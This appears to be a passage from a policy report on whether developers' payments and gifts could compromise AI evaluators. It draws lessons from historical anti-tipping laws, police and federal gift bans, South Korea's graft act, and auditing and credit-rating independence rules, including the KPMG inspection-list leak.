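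He was a partisan, and his numbers should be read with caution. To reach his figure of five million tip-takers, he took the census count of everyone in domestic or personal service, about 3.8 million people in 1910, rounded it up, and then raised it again for growth. He also compared tipping with slavery and with the tribute American ships once paid to the Barbary pirates. He objected mainly to servility. He believed that a tip paid one citizen to act as the inferior of another, which a democracy couldn't tolerate.

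The laws are a poor test of a rule aimed only at corrupted judgment, because their supporters had mixed motives. Some wanted to stop waiters cheating their employers, some objected to servility, and Tennessee's salesmen wanted to save money. The writer at Lawyers, Guns & Money suspects that southern states also wanted to keep Black workers poor, but offers no evidence.

### Arrests, court cases and general disregard

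Iowa's law took effect in July 1915. About a month later, a clergyman named H. L. Houghton was waiting for a shave in a Sioux City barber shop when he saw a customer slip one of the barbers 25 cents. Mullenbach (2016), who writes a column on Iowa history, recounts that Houghton reported it at once and a constable arrested the barber, T. J. Dunahoo. Dunahoo had to post a $200 bond to be released.

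Mullenbach writes that Iowa punished givers as well as takers, but the statute covers only employees who accept or solicit a tip. Her other example is from February 1916, when President Woodrow Wilson and his wife stayed at a hotel in Des Moines. Mrs Wilson gave a cloakroom attendant a quarter and a waitress a $5 gold piece, and the president gave a messenger boy a dime. Nobody expected the authorities to enforce the law. Under the statute, only the three workers had committed an offence.

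Dunahoo's case ended in the Iowa Supreme Court, which ruled for him four to two in *Dunahoo v. Huber* (1919). Dunahoo worked at one of the shop's two chairs and his employer, Murphy, worked at the other. If the customer had given the 25 cents to Murphy, nobody would have broken the law. Chief Justice Ladd saw no reason to punish one barber for what the other could freely do, and held that the statute violated the Iowa constitution's guarantee of equal privileges.

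The majority also doubted that tips necessarily harm employers. A worker who earns a set amount per job can give a customer extra care without costing the employer anything. The judges thought harm was likely only where the employer paid for the worker's time and the worker spent more of it on customers who tipped. Customers usually tip after the service, so the majority saw the tip as a sign of satisfaction rather than a purchase.

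Justice Evans dissented. He thought the legislature could reasonably forbid employees to take tips without also forbidding employers, because a tip tends to get the customer something extra at the employer's expense. If the purpose was to prevent bribery, Evans had the better argument, since an owner who gives away his own time cheats nobody. The majority's view is stronger if tipping is bad for the public whoever gets the money.

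Evaluation of AI systems seems closer to the majority's case, because paying a laboratory's owner can mislead the readers of a safety report as much as paying one of its testers. A rule that barred testers from taking a developer's money but let the laboratory take it would have the same flaw as Iowa's law.

The other reported case was about the law's notice requirement rather than a tip. A grand jury indicted A. Angelo, who owned the Metropolitan Cafe in Mississippi, for allegedly failing in January 1915 to display two copies of the anti-tipping law. The Mississippi Supreme Court let him off because the statute punished the person in charge of a café for allowing tips but not for failing to put up the notices. The judges guessed that the legislature mainly wanted to destroy the tipping habit and that the notices were incidental.

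These cases reached appeal because each raised a question of law, so they show little about how many waiters may have paid a small fine in a local court. Scott provides better evidence of general disregard, writing that people in Washington had ignored the ban so widely that the legislature repealed it. Scott wanted stronger laws, so he had good reason to play this down. Sablik reaches the same conclusion about all six states in that count.

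### Why people ignored the laws

One common explanation is that both sides gained from tips, but that can't be the whole explanation. Bribes also benefit both sides, and Washington kept its law against bribing employees when it stopped banning tips. With a tip, the waiter got money, and the customer got better service or avoided worse. Mullenbach reports that when Iowa's law took effect, waiters predicted cold soup and steaks like "fried shoes". Scott insisted that most customers hated tipping and paid out of fear. That may be true, but those customers still had a reason to pay.

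It mattered more that hardly anyone complained, because the people who lost out when others tipped didn't know it. A hotel guest couldn't know that someone else had tipped a quarter to get the better slice of beef. The tips themselves were easy to detect. They changed hands in full view, and a clergyman with no stake in the matter was able to report one. The police could have found thousands if they had wanted to.

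Scott's proposal for an ideal law would have made this worse. He wanted the other two parties to be convicted automatically if the customer, the worker or the employer was convicted. A customer who paid a waiter and then reported him for demanding the money would have been helping to convict himself. Iowa's law did not punish the customer, so it was at least safe to complain. Anyone writing a rule for evaluators faces the same choice, because a developer's employee who knows about an improper payment is less likely to report it if the report could lead to their own conviction.

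Tips were also small and usually left no record because they were paid in cash. Lawyers, Guns & Money asks whether the police were really going to raid a restaurant over a dollar, when an arrest, a hearing and an appeal cost far more than any tip. This helps explain why the laws were hard to enforce in restaurants, but it has little bearing on evaluators, since a developer would normally pay a laboratory by bank transfer and record the payment in its accounts.

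Employers' reliance on tips is probably the most important explanation. Employers who gained from tipping were no longer its victims, and no other victim could have watched the staff. In 1915 a federal commission on working conditions questioned the Pullman Company, which ran sleeping cars on the railways and employed about 6,500 porters. Their pay started at $27.50 a month, and the general manager conceded that tips "have something to do with" the rate. Scott guessed that without tips the company would have had to pay at least $60 a month, which would mean that tips saved it more than $2.5 million a year. The porters' evidence supports the view that tips made up for low wages. One man with 21 years' service received $42 a month from the company and about $75 from passengers, and the porters testified that they couldn't live without the tips.

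A ban would have cut such a man's income by nearly two-thirds unless Pullman raised his wages. South Carolina's law didn't require employers to make up the difference, and it ruled out one of the easier ways to do so by forbidding them to add a charge to the bill and pass it on as a tip. Employers could still have raised prices and paid higher wages, but they had no reason to want that if customers were already paying the staff.

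Some private bans took the opposite approach. Scott quotes a newspaper report about a Midwestern dry goods store that sent its buyers to New York and forbade them to accept anything from wholesalers there, even lunch. The store gave them an allowance large enough to pay for their own entertainment. The Hotel Stowell in Los Angeles banned tips, and the labour leader Samuel Gompers praised its service after a stay. One guest's praise is weak evidence that the ban worked, and nobody recorded whether the store's buyers obeyed. But both employers wanted their bans, and the store also replaced what the gifts had provided. If a rule stopped developers from paying evaluators, the evaluators would need another source of income, or both sides would have a reason to work around the rule.

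Mentzer's explanation is Prohibition, the national ban on alcohol that began in 1920. As Sablik reports it, hotels had used profits from alcohol to subsidize food and rooms. When those profits disappeared, tips became attractive to hotels because they reduced the pressure to raise wages. Many hotels also turned their bars into lunch counters and charged for each dish separately. A tip could no longer buy a bigger share of a common tray, so it looked less like a bribe.

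Prohibition can only partly explain why the laws ended. Washington repealed its law seven years before national Prohibition began, and the Iowa ruling came in March 1919, also before it began. The loss of alcohol revenue may have helped end the laws in Tennessee and Mississippi. But Pullman was already relying on tips in 1915, so Prohibition probably strengthened an interest in tipping that some employers already had.

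### When a ban deters

Someone who weighs only costs and gains will obey a ban if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the penalty, is greater than the gain from breaking it. If p is the chance of being caught and punished, F the penalty and g the gain, the condition is

p × F > g.

In the Sioux City case, the barber gained 25 cents. For the expected fine to exceed that gain, the authorities had to punish more than one tip in 20 (0.25 ÷ 5, or 5%) at Iowa's minimum fine of $5, and more than one in 100 at the maximum of $25.

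Nobody recorded the actual rate. If, for illustration, it was one in 1,000, the expected fine was between half a cent and 2.5 cents, against a gain of 25 cents. At that rate, only a fine above $250 would have deterred the barber, and the highest maximum in any of the states was Washington's, at $250. Thirty days in jail would have cost him about $64 at his basic pay of $15 a week, but the expected loss was only about 6 cents.

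The fines were even less of a deterrent to workers who received tips regularly. If a Pullman porter in Tennessee collected $75 a month in tips and paid the maximum $25 fine every month, he would still have kept $50 a month.

The formula leaves out some costs. Dunahoo had to find $200 for his bond and hire a lawyer, which would have put off many barbers whatever the fine. The formula also assumes that people calculate, but Scott thought the average customer was more afraid of breaking the custom than the law. Still, the gap between 2.5 cents and 25 cents is wide enough that the conclusion doesn't depend on precise figures.

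A fixed fine becomes too small as payments grow. If the chance of being caught is one in ten, again only for illustration, the penalty for a $13,000 payment to an evaluator has to be worth more than $130,000 to deter it. One remedy is to set the fine at k times the payment. The size of the payment then no longer matters, and the fine deters if the chance of being caught, p, is greater than 1/k. A fine of three times the payment, the top multiple for bribing a federal official, therefore deters only if the authorities catch more than a third of cases. If they catch fewer, prison or the loss of a licence can add to the penalty.

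The other remedy is to raise p. Iowa did this for the free railway passes that companies had used to influence politicians. A 1907 law restricted the passes and required a sworn statement each year of who had received them. Bowers's *The Fruits of Iowa Progressivism, 1900-1915* credits the law with ending the passes' political influence. Nobody could have kept such a list of tips, but developers could easily keep one of their payments to evaluators.

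### Differences between waiters and evaluators

Seven states are a small sample, and the records are sparse. There seem to be no figures on how much people tipped before and after the bans, so the laws may have reduced tipping somewhat even though most people ignored them. Repeal dates also don't show when enforcement stopped. Mississippi kept its law for 14 years, but the police may have stopped enforcing it in the first month or never enforced it at all.

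The workers also held no position of public trust. A barber who spent five extra minutes on a generous customer did little harm, and other customers could see it and go elsewhere. This may be why the public tolerated illegal tipping, whereas gift bans on officials have survived. People who rely on a safety report can't watch the evaluator as those customers could watch the barber.

Tips were easy to recognize, but a proper fee, grant or job offer to an evaluator can look just like an improper one. The tipping laws are little help with that problem because most of them banned every tip. Georgia's law banned only tips meant to influence the worker, but its placard for customers stated that all tipping was illegal.

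## How gift bans on police, officials, teachers and journalists have been enforced

Bans on gifts to people with public duties have survived, unlike the laws against tipping, but enforcement varies widely. Many American police departments forbid free coffee and meals, but some officers accept them anyway. U.S. federal agencies discipline about two dozen employees a year over gifts. South Korea penalizes several hundred people a year under a law that also covers private school teachers and journalists, who are in much the same position as private AI evaluators.

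### Free meals for police officers

In 1970 the mayor of New York set up the Knapp Commission to investigate police corruption, after Officer Frank Serpico took allegations to the press. According to EBSCO's *Knapp Commission*, the commission divided corrupt officers into "meat-eaters", who aggressively sought bribes, and "grass-eaters", who took what people offered them. It found that the most widespread misconduct was accepting free meals, free goods and small cash payments. Large-scale graft was rarer and much worse. *What Frank Serpico Started* (Walinsky 1973) cites a case from the final report in which an officer covered up for two mobsters for $2,000.

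The police department dismissed many officers and supervisors after the investigation, and prosecutors brought criminal cases. But the department could punish officers for protecting mobsters without a rule against free meals, so the dismissals are weak evidence that it enforced that rule. doc.surf's *Knapp Commission* lists the commission's main remedies, which included holding commanders accountable for their subordinates and placing undercover informants in every precinct. Those measures make sense against organized graft but would be an expensive way to stop officers from accepting free meals.

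A police department is more likely to act when an officer demands gifts. A Starbucks in Daytona Beach, Florida, gave police officers free drip coffee. The department fired a lieutenant who insisted on free lattes and other premium drinks, according to Law Officer's *The Free Cup of Coffee, Revisited* (2008).

Refusing a gift can also be awkward. Borelli, who writes for a police audience, describes restaurant managers who took offence when officers tried to pay full price. One officer solved this by adding the discount to the server's tip. A convenience store clerk told Borelli that "cop coffee is free". These are anecdotes, and reliable figures on how many officers obey gratuity bans seem to be scarce.

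There is a little more evidence on whether free food changes how officers work. In *Do You Want Extra Police Coverage With Those Fries?*, Deleon-Granados and Wells (1998) observed 20 randomly chosen restaurants, fast-food outlets and convenience stores in a medium-sized midwestern city. Over seven days, they counted the seconds that police officers spent at or near each one during random one-hour blocks between 2 p.m. and 1 a.m. Places that offered officers free or discounted food got more police time than similar places that didn't.

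The study is small, and the cause could be reversed, since a shop that already has many police customers may be more likely to offer them a discount. But the study's explanation for the difference is plausible and doesn't depend on officers feeling grateful. An officer has to go to the shop to collect the coffee, so the shop gets a police presence that its competitors don't. Similarly, an evaluator with free computing credits from one developer might spend more time on that developer's models simply because they are cheap to test, and rival models would get less scrutiny.

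### The slippery-slope argument

Many supporters of strict bans believe that small gifts lead to large ones. Benson and Skinner (1988), in *Doughnut Shop Ethics*, urged police administrators to prohibit free coffee and doughnuts because these gifts encourage attitudes that may lead to more serious corruption. Feldberg (1985), in *Gratuities, Corruption, and the Democratic Ethos of Policing*, was sceptical, because most officers distinguish between a gratuity given with nothing expected in return and a bribe to neglect their duties.

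The Knapp Commission's findings can't establish whether accepting free coffee leads police officers to take bribes. Suppose, for illustration, that 900 of a city's 1,000 officers accept free coffee and 20 of those 900 go on to take large bribes. Every seriously corrupt officer started with coffee, which makes it look as if coffee leads to bribery, but about 98% of the officers who accepted coffee never went any further. To show that coffee causes bribery, a study would have to compare officers who accepted it with similar officers who never did.

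The commission also argued that grass-eaters mattered because there were so many of them, which made corruption respectable and discouraged honest officers from reporting it. An officer who has eaten free meals for years is badly placed to report a partner who takes cash. This argument seems more convincing than the claim about individual decline, since it holds even if no officer who accepts free coffee goes on to take bribes.

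The giver may also remember a gift differently from the recipient. Law Officer's *There's No Such Thing as a Free Cup of Coffee* describes a restaurant owner who kept a notebook listing the names, dates and costs of free meals he had given police officers. When police arrested his son for drunk driving, he took the notebook to the district attorney's office to try to get the case dropped. The officers may have thought of each meal as a kindness. eCampusOntario's textbook chapter *Gratuities* compares free coffee to an insurance policy for the business that provides it.

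On the other side, *Free Cup of Coffee?*, an article for police officers, argues that people whom the public trusts with life-and-death decisions can be trusted with half-price coffee, and that officers should be free to accept a brownie from a grateful nun. But the patrol study calls into question officers' confidence in their own judgment, which weakens the first point. The article is more convincing when it says that a policy is only as strong as the will to enforce it. If a department bans small gifts but ignores violations, its officers learn that the gift rules are optional.

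The case for a ban doesn't depend on the slippery slope argument. Feldberg doubted that argument but still thought that gifts could lead officers to divide their time unequally between businesses that give and businesses that don't, which is a harm even if no officer ever takes a bribe.

### Federal employees

The federal gift rules involve far more administration than the police bans. More than 7,400 people, most of them part-time, helped run the executive branch's ethics programmes in 2025, according to the U.S. Office of Government Ethics' *Results from the Annual Agency Ethics Program Questionnaire*. Officials filed about 440,000 financial disclosure reports, more than 99% of those required. Gifts were among the subjects employees most often asked for advice about.

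Discipline for taking gifts is nevertheless rare. In 2025, agencies took 1,098 disciplinary actions, from written reprimands to dismissal, for breaches of the standards of conduct. Of these, 18 involved gifts from outside sources, 9 involved gifts between employees, and 506 involved misuse of position. The agencies have roughly two million civilian employees, so they took less than one action over an outside gift for every 100,000 employees.

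Criminal punishment for gratuities is rarer still. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Chapter Three Adjustments* shows that in fiscal year 2025 federal judges sentenced 200 people under the guideline for bribery and one under the guideline for gratuities. According to Justia's *Offenses Involving Public Officials and Violations of Federal Election Campaign Laws*, the gratuity guideline also covers illegal loans and gifts to bank examiners, so the one case may not have been a § 201(c) offense.

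If those two counts are combined, agencies handled 18 of 19 outside-gift cases, or about 95%, through discipline. That share is rough because the one person sentenced may have been a giver rather than an employee, the counts cover slightly different years, and prosecutors can charge what looks like a gratuity under another law. The commission's figures also leave out cases with incomplete records.

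The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Bribery Offenses* counts 204 bribery and gratuity cases in fiscal year 2025. Of those sentenced, 72% received prison time, and the average sentence was 21 months. Federal prosecutors won 334 official corruption convictions in fiscal year 2023, and local officials were the largest group, with 80, according to TRAC's *Modest Increase in Official Corruption Convictions in 2023* (2024).

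Conflict-of-interest figures show better how agencies and prosecutors divide the work. In 2025 agencies referred 141 possible violations of the conflict-of-interest and related ethics laws to the Department of Justice. These laws include § 209, on outside salaries, but not § 201, on bribes and gratuities. Prosecutors accepted 8 referrals, declined 121 and had not decided on 12 by the end of the year. Agencies took disciplinary or corrective action in 75 of the 141 cases. In another 28 the employee left before the agency had decided what to do, which shows the weakness of relying on workplace discipline alone.

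Campaign Legal Center (2026), a watchdog group, sees the 2025 record as evidence that ethics programmes are eroding systemically and that violations persistently go unreported and unprosecuted. Agencies also supply the figures themselves, and the Office of Government Ethics does not independently verify them. But both totals were lower a few years earlier: FedManager's *The State of Government Ethics*, published in 2021, reported 752 disciplinary actions and 44 referrals. The increase makes a general collapse less likely, though it doesn't prove that enforcement has improved, since violations may have risen too.

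In the 2025 figures, outside experts and consultants on temporary federal appointments filed only 104 of the 142 public disclosure reports required of them, or 73%, compared with 99% for public filers as a whole. These temporary experts are the federal workers most like AI evaluators. Some of the missing reports may have innocent explanations, but a rule that relies on disclosure by outside specialists would need someone to follow up with those who don't file.

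### South Korea's ban on gifts to teachers and journalists

South Korea's Improper Solicitation and Graft Act, which took effect on September 28, 2016, is often called the Kim Young-ran Act after the former head of the country's anti-corruption commission who proposed it. Earlier bribery laws punished payments only if they were connected with a favour. The conglomerate CJ Group's staff guide, *청탁금지법 COMPLIANCE 가이드(3판)*, explains that the new act requires no such link and treats improper requests and improper gifts as separate offences. The recipient, the giver and the giver's company are all liable.

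The act applies to public officials, to staff at schools and media companies, including private ones, and in some respects to their spouses. Anyone it covers who accepts more than 1 million won (about $900 in 2016) at one time, or more than 3 million won in a year, from the same giver faces up to three years in prison or a fine of up to 30 million won, even if the gift is unrelated to their job. Smaller gifts are illegal if they relate to the recipient's duties, and the civil fine is two to five times the gift's value. By the deterrence formula used for the tipping laws, a fine of twice the value is enough on its own only if the authorities catch at least half of violations, and a fine of five times the value only if they catch at least a fifth.

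At first the act allowed meals worth up to 30,000 won (about $27), other gifts up to 50,000 won, and wedding or funeral gifts up to 100,000 won. Farmers, fishing businesses and restaurants objected, and the government has since loosened most of the limits. In 2018 it raised the limit for farm and fishery products to 100,000 won but cut the limit for wedding and funeral money to 50,000 won. In 2023 it raised the farm and fishery limit again, to 150,000 won, or 300,000 won around the two main holidays. In 2024 it raised the meal limit to 50,000 won. It made these changes more because of lost sales and rising prices than because of evidence about which gifts corrupt people.

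A gift below the limit can still be illegal if the giver has a direct stake in the recipient's work. In one of the first cases, a woman in Chuncheon sent a box of rice cakes worth 45,000 won to the police officer handling her complaint. The officer returned the box and reported it, and a court fined the woman 90,000 won, twice the value of the cakes. A developer that sent a gift to someone testing its model would be in much the same position.

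A leaflet from the Anti-Corruption and Civil Rights Commission lists separate limits for paid lectures: 400,000 won an hour for officials and 1 million won for school and media staff. Anyone who receives more and fails to report and return the excess can be fined up to 5 million won. The act therefore extends a public-sector rule to private people but still allows them some outside income, with a higher limit than for officials. A rule for AI evaluators could similarly allow speaking and consulting fees up to a limit.

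Before the act took effect, the Korean Bar Association, the Journalists Association of Korea and others challenged it in the Constitutional Court. They argued that it defined public officials too broadly by including journalists and private school employees. In July 2016 the court upheld the act, voting seven to two on that question. The majority reasoned that education and the press influence the whole of society, so corruption in them does wide damage. The same argument could justify covering AI evaluators, whose reports can affect many people who never hired them. But an American court might give more weight to the freedom of private organizations.

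Korean authorities received 14,818 reports of violations from 2016 to the end of 2023 and sanctioned 2,197 people, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Last Year’s Reports of Violations of the Anti-Graft Act Hit Record Low*. In 2023 they sanctioned 318 people, about 12 times as many as U.S. federal agencies disciplined over gifts in 2025. The comparison is rough because the Korean figures include local officials, teachers, journalists and people who gave the gifts.

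| Type of violation, 2016–2023 | Reports | People sanctioned | Sanctions per 100 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting money or gifts | 5,764 | 2,074 | 36 |
| Improper requests | 8,630 | 111 | 1.3 |
| Excessive lecture fees | 424 | 12 | 2.8 |

One report can lead to sanctions against several people, so the last column is not a success rate. Even so, the gap between gifts and requests is very large. Investigators can check a gift's value against a limit, but they have to judge whether a request was improper. Many of the reported requests may also have been harmless. This supports a flat gift ban over a rule that depends on the parties' intent.

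Most sanctions are civil or disciplinary. The Asia Business Daily's *416 Public Officials Sanctioned Under the Anti-Graft Act Last Year* reports that of the 416 people sanctioned in 2022, 289 received civil fines, 100 received disciplinary fines and 27, or about 6%, received criminal penalties. The commission also found 24 cases that institutions had mishandled, some by disciplining an employee for taking money and then closing the case without referring it for investigation.

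There is less evidence of the act's wider effects. In its first weeks, officials cancelled dinners or split the bill in cheaper cafeterias, and expensive restaurants, florists and golf courses reported losing business. A Gallup Korea survey in October 2016 found that 71% of people supported the law. These reports suggest that behaviour changed quickly, at least for a while, but they don't show whether officials made fairer decisions or teachers gave fairer grades.

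Later trends are hard to interpret. Reports rose from 1,568 in 2017 to more than 4,000 in 2018 and then declined. The commission believes the law has become a norm of daily life, but CJ Group's guide says some people have grown rather insensitive to it over time. People may also have lost interest in reporting. Sanctions did not fall steadily with reports, rising from 321 in 2021 to 416 in 2022 before dropping to 318. The commission now plans to expand protection and rewards for people who report corruption and to widen its own investigative powers, according to Shin & Kim's *공직자의 민간부문 부정청탁 금지 등* (2026).

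### Comparison with the tipping laws

Five features help to explain why some of these bans have worked better than others.

| | Tipping laws | U.S. police bans | U.S. federal gift ban | South Korea's act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who loses out and can complain | Employers and other customers, who rarely knew | Shops that get less police time, which rarely know | Taxpayers and rival bidders; colleagues may notice | Other parents, readers and citizens; anyone can report |
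| Does pay replace the gift? | Often not; some workers lived on tips | Yes, officers have salaries | Yes | Mostly, with some lecture fees allowed |
| Are there records? | Almost none | Few | Financial disclosures from many staff | Required reports of improper gifts and paid lectures |
| Does the employer support the ban? | Often not, because tips kept wages down | Officially, but commanders vary | Generally, through ethics offices | Generally, but some institutions mishandle cases |
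| Is there discipline short of prosecution? | Only if the employer wanted it | Yes, up to dismissal | Yes, and agencies use it far more than courts | Yes, along with civil fines |

Some police officers take free coffee even though they don't need it to live on and their departments can fire them, which suggests that a salary and a disciplinary system are not enough to stop gifts. Police bans share two weaknesses with the tipping laws. Hardly anyone records the gifts, and the businesses that lose police attention don't know they are losing it. The federal and Korean systems keep better records, but they also differ from police departments in many other ways, so three examples can't show which feature matters most.

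Reports seem to matter a good deal to enforcement in South Korea. People who receive an improper gift must report it, usually to the head of their institution, though they can also report it to the anti-corruption commission, a supervisory body, state auditors or investigators. The Chuncheon officer had a strong reason to report the rice cakes, because keeping quiet could have put the officer at risk too. Scott's ideal tipping law would have discouraged such reports.

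For AI evaluators, records would be the easiest feature to copy. Pay and employer support would be harder, because a laboratory that depends on developers' fees is more like the Pullman porters, who relied on tips, than a salaried police officer. Its managers may also want the money as much as its staff do. Employer discipline wouldn't work when the laboratory itself takes the gift, so a rule for evaluators would need an outside body that can receive complaints and penalize both the laboratory and the tester.

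## Rules and scandals in financial auditing, credit rating and medicine

Many AI evaluators depend on developers for money or access, so rules for police officers and officials with secure salaries are an imperfect guide to regulating them. Financial auditors and credit raters are a closer match, because the company they examine usually pays their main fee. American law allows that fee but limits other benefits, including gifts, side contracts, job offers and shares. Doctors differ because patients and insurers pay them, but drug companies also offer them meals and consulting work.

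### Auditors who depend on their clients

An American company that sells shares to the public must have an outside accounting firm audit its yearly accounts. Investors rely on the audit, but the company pays for it. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, so an objection to Enron's accounts could have cost Andersen more than $50 million a year. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which restricted the other work that auditors could do for the companies they audited but let companies keep paying for their own audits.

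Under *§ 78j–1* of the U.S. Code, an accounting firm may not sell an audit client bookkeeping, valuations, actuarial work, management services, investment banking or legal advice, among other things. Some of these services would also have the firm checking its own work. For example, a firm that valued a factory for the accounts would then have to audit that valuation. An AI laboratory has the same problem if it helps design a developer's internal tests and later assesses them. Tax advice and other services that the Act doesn't ban need advance approval from the company's audit committee, and the company must disclose them to investors.

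The Act also has a cooling-off period. If someone who worked on a company's audit becomes its chief executive, chief financial officer, controller or chief accounting officer, the accounting firm may not begin another audit of that company within a year of that person's audit work. The person can take the job, but the company has to find a new auditor. The statute covers only top posts, so an audit manager could take a lower-level job in the client's finance department the next day and the firm could keep the audit. A similar rule for AI would miss most of the moves that matter, because a tester who leaves for a developer is likely to take an ordinary research job.

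Sarbanes-Oxley also put the audit committee, made up of directors who may take no consulting fees from the company, in charge of hiring the auditor. The committee appoints the accounting firm, sets its pay and oversees its work, though the company must still provide the money. This arrangement makes sense in auditing because directors represent the shareholders, who are among the main users of the audit. It would help less in AI, where many of the people at risk from an unsafe model own no shares in the developer.

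### The rule against influencing auditors

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, added a rule that applies to the audited company. Rule 13b2-2 forbids officers, directors and anyone acting under their direction to coerce, manipulate, mislead or fraudulently influence an auditor. They are liable if they knew or should have known that their action, if successful, could make the company's financial statements materially misleading.

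The SEC's *Improper Influence on Conduct of Audits* (2003), the release that accompanied the rule, gives examples of improper influence. They include bribes and "other financial incentives, including offering future employment or contracts for non-audit services". They also include threats to cancel a contract if the auditor objects to the company's accounting, and attempts to have a partner who objects taken off the audit. The commission chose not to put these examples in the rule itself, so they are guidance.

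Some commenters wanted job offers and side contracts removed from the list, since the Act already had a cooling-off period and required approval for other services. The SEC refused, reasoning that a job or contract could comply with those rules and still give an auditor a reason to be lenient. It also acknowledged that companies have many legitimate reasons to hire people and to award or cancel contracts. Companies break the rule only if they use the job or contract to influence the audit improperly.

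Bribery prosecutors must prove corrupt intent, but the SEC does not have to prove that an executive meant to falsify the accounts. The release describes an executive who stops an auditor from carrying out a required check in order to hide his own embezzlement. His purpose was to conceal the theft, but he should have known that the accounts might be wrong as a result. Trying to stop the auditor breaks the rule even if the auditor resists.

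Rule 13b2-2 can apply before the company hires the auditor, and again later, when the auditor decides whether the company may reuse an old report. A rule for AI evaluators would need similar breadth, because a developer may want to cite last year's assessment when it sells this year's model. Only the authorities can enforce Rule 13b2-2, so investors cannot sue under it. The rule also probably doesn't cover a thank-you payment for an honest audit, because the payment could not make the accounts misleading unless the company hoped to influence the next audit.

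### The leaked inspection lists at KPMG

Sarbanes-Oxley created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to check the auditors. It is a nonprofit corporation under SEC oversight, and its staff are not federal employees. Every year it selects some of the audits done by the largest firms for close review, and keeps the selection secret until shortly before the review so that the firms can't improve their paperwork.

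In 2014 KPMG, one of the largest accounting firms, received about twice as many negative inspection findings as its competitors. It tried to improve its results, partly by recruiting staff from the PCAOB, the U.S. audit regulator. According to the trial evidence summarized in *Former KPMG Executive And Former PCAOB Employee Convicted Of Wire Fraud* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York), Brian Sweet left the PCAOB for KPMG in 2015 and gave his new colleagues that year's inspection list at the request of David Middendorf, who was in charge of audit quality.

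Jeffrey Wada, who still worked at the PCAOB, gave the next two lists to Cynthia Holder, a former PCAOB inspector who had moved to KPMG. In January 2017, after the PCAOB had passed him over for promotion, Wada left Holder a voicemail about the "grocery list", his name for the preliminary selections. He also sent her his résumé and asked her to help him get a job at KPMG. The SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019) describes how KPMG staff used the lists to revise work papers for audits after the firm had issued its reports. The scheme ended when Sweet told a KPMG partner that one of her audits was on the list, and she reported it.

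The prosecutors' summary mentions no promise of a job for Wada. He seems to have given KPMG something valuable in the hope that it would hire him, so the case fits neither the usual definition of a bribe nor of a gratuity. A ban on accepting gifts would not have covered this, because he had received nothing. To address this risk, the federal ethics rules require officials to stop work on a company before they pursue a job there, and a rule for AI evaluators could do the same.

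A jury convicted Middendorf and Wada of wire fraud in March 2019 but acquitted them of conspiring to defraud the United States. Holder, Sweet and two other KPMG employees pleaded guilty. Courts later threw out all six convictions because wire fraud requires the theft of money or property. In 2022 a federal appeals court held, in *United States v. Blaszczak*, that advance knowledge of an agency's planned regulation was not government property. Prosecutors conceded that the evidence hadn't shown that the inspection lists were property either, and in December 2023 the appeals court sent the case back for dismissal, according to King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin*. Holder's convictions were the last to be thrown out, in March 2024, after she had served eight months in prison, as Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024) reports.

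The other penalties lasted longer. KPMG had paid $50 million to settle the SEC's case, which also covered widespread cheating on internal training exams. According to Bloomberg Government's *KPMG Inspection Cheating Case Wraps But Painful Lessons Linger* (2024), the SEC barred all six people from practising before it, and most lost or gave up their accounting licences. The PCAOB (2022) fined KPMG's former head of audit $100,000 for failing to supervise them, its largest penalty on an individual in a settled case.

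The courts did not find the conduct acceptable, but prosecutors had used a law that protects property, and the harm was to the honesty of the inspections. Test questions for an AI model are confidential in much the same way as the inspection lists, and a developer that saw the questions early could train its model to pass. A law on AI evaluation would be safer if it made leaking or soliciting confidential test plans an offence, so that prosecutors did not have to rely on fraud charges.

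### The $25 limit for credit analysts

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors use ratings to choose bonds, but at the largest agencies, the company or government that sells the bonds (the issuer) pays for the rating. SEC Rule 17g-5 (Code of Federal Regulations, *§ 240.17g-5*, 2021) lists issuers' fees for ratings and fees for other services as conflicts of interest, but permits them if the agency discloses the conflict and has written procedures for managing it.

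The rule bans some other conflicts outright. An agency may not rate a company if the agency, an analyst who worked on the rating or a person who approves it owns shares in that company. It also may not issue a rating if the analyst or approver has taken gifts or entertainment from the issuer. The only exception is for items provided in the course of normal business, such as at a meeting, and worth no more than $25 in total. A $20 bottle of wine sent to an analyst's home would probably break the rule. People who help determine ratings also may not negotiate the fees for them.

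Fees are limited indirectly, because an agency may not issue a rating for a client that supplied 10% or more of its revenue in the previous financial year. This cap is hardest on small agencies. In March 2026 the SEC refused to exempt Egan-Jones Ratings, which had received an unusually large request from one client, according to Bloomberg Law's *Egan-Jones Criticizes SEC Over Client Concentration Limits* (2026). An AI evaluator whose only income was equal fees from developers would need at least 11 clients to keep each one under 10%, and there may not be that many developers of the most advanced models. The cap would therefore force most evaluators to find other income, which may be good if such income is available.

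For bonds backed by pools of loans, the rule also helps rival agencies publish their own ratings without being hired by the issuer. The agency that the issuer hires must keep a list of the ratings it is working on, and the issuer must promise to give qualifying rivals the same information it gives that agency. Rivals that look at 10 or more of these bonds in a year must rate at least a tenth of them to keep their access. An AI law could similarly require a developer to give a second evaluator the same access as the one it paid, although somebody would still have to fund the second evaluator's work.

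### Standard & Poor's changes who pays

Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until July 1974. The two agencies rated many of the same bonds, so researchers can compare S&P's ratings before and after the change, using Moody's ratings as a benchmark. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) makes this comparison for corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978.

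While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's for the same bonds. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. Jiang and colleagues estimated that the average rise was about 20% of a rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up a full category and the rest had not moved. The rise cut the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points, saving the issuer $51,000 a year at 1974 prices.

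The comparison with Moody's rules out changes that affected all bond ratings, such as a general improvement in companies' finances, but not some other change at S&P at about the same time. However, S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or had lower credit quality, whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. A general change in S&P's methods would not obviously have affected only those bonds, so the fee is the most likely explanation.

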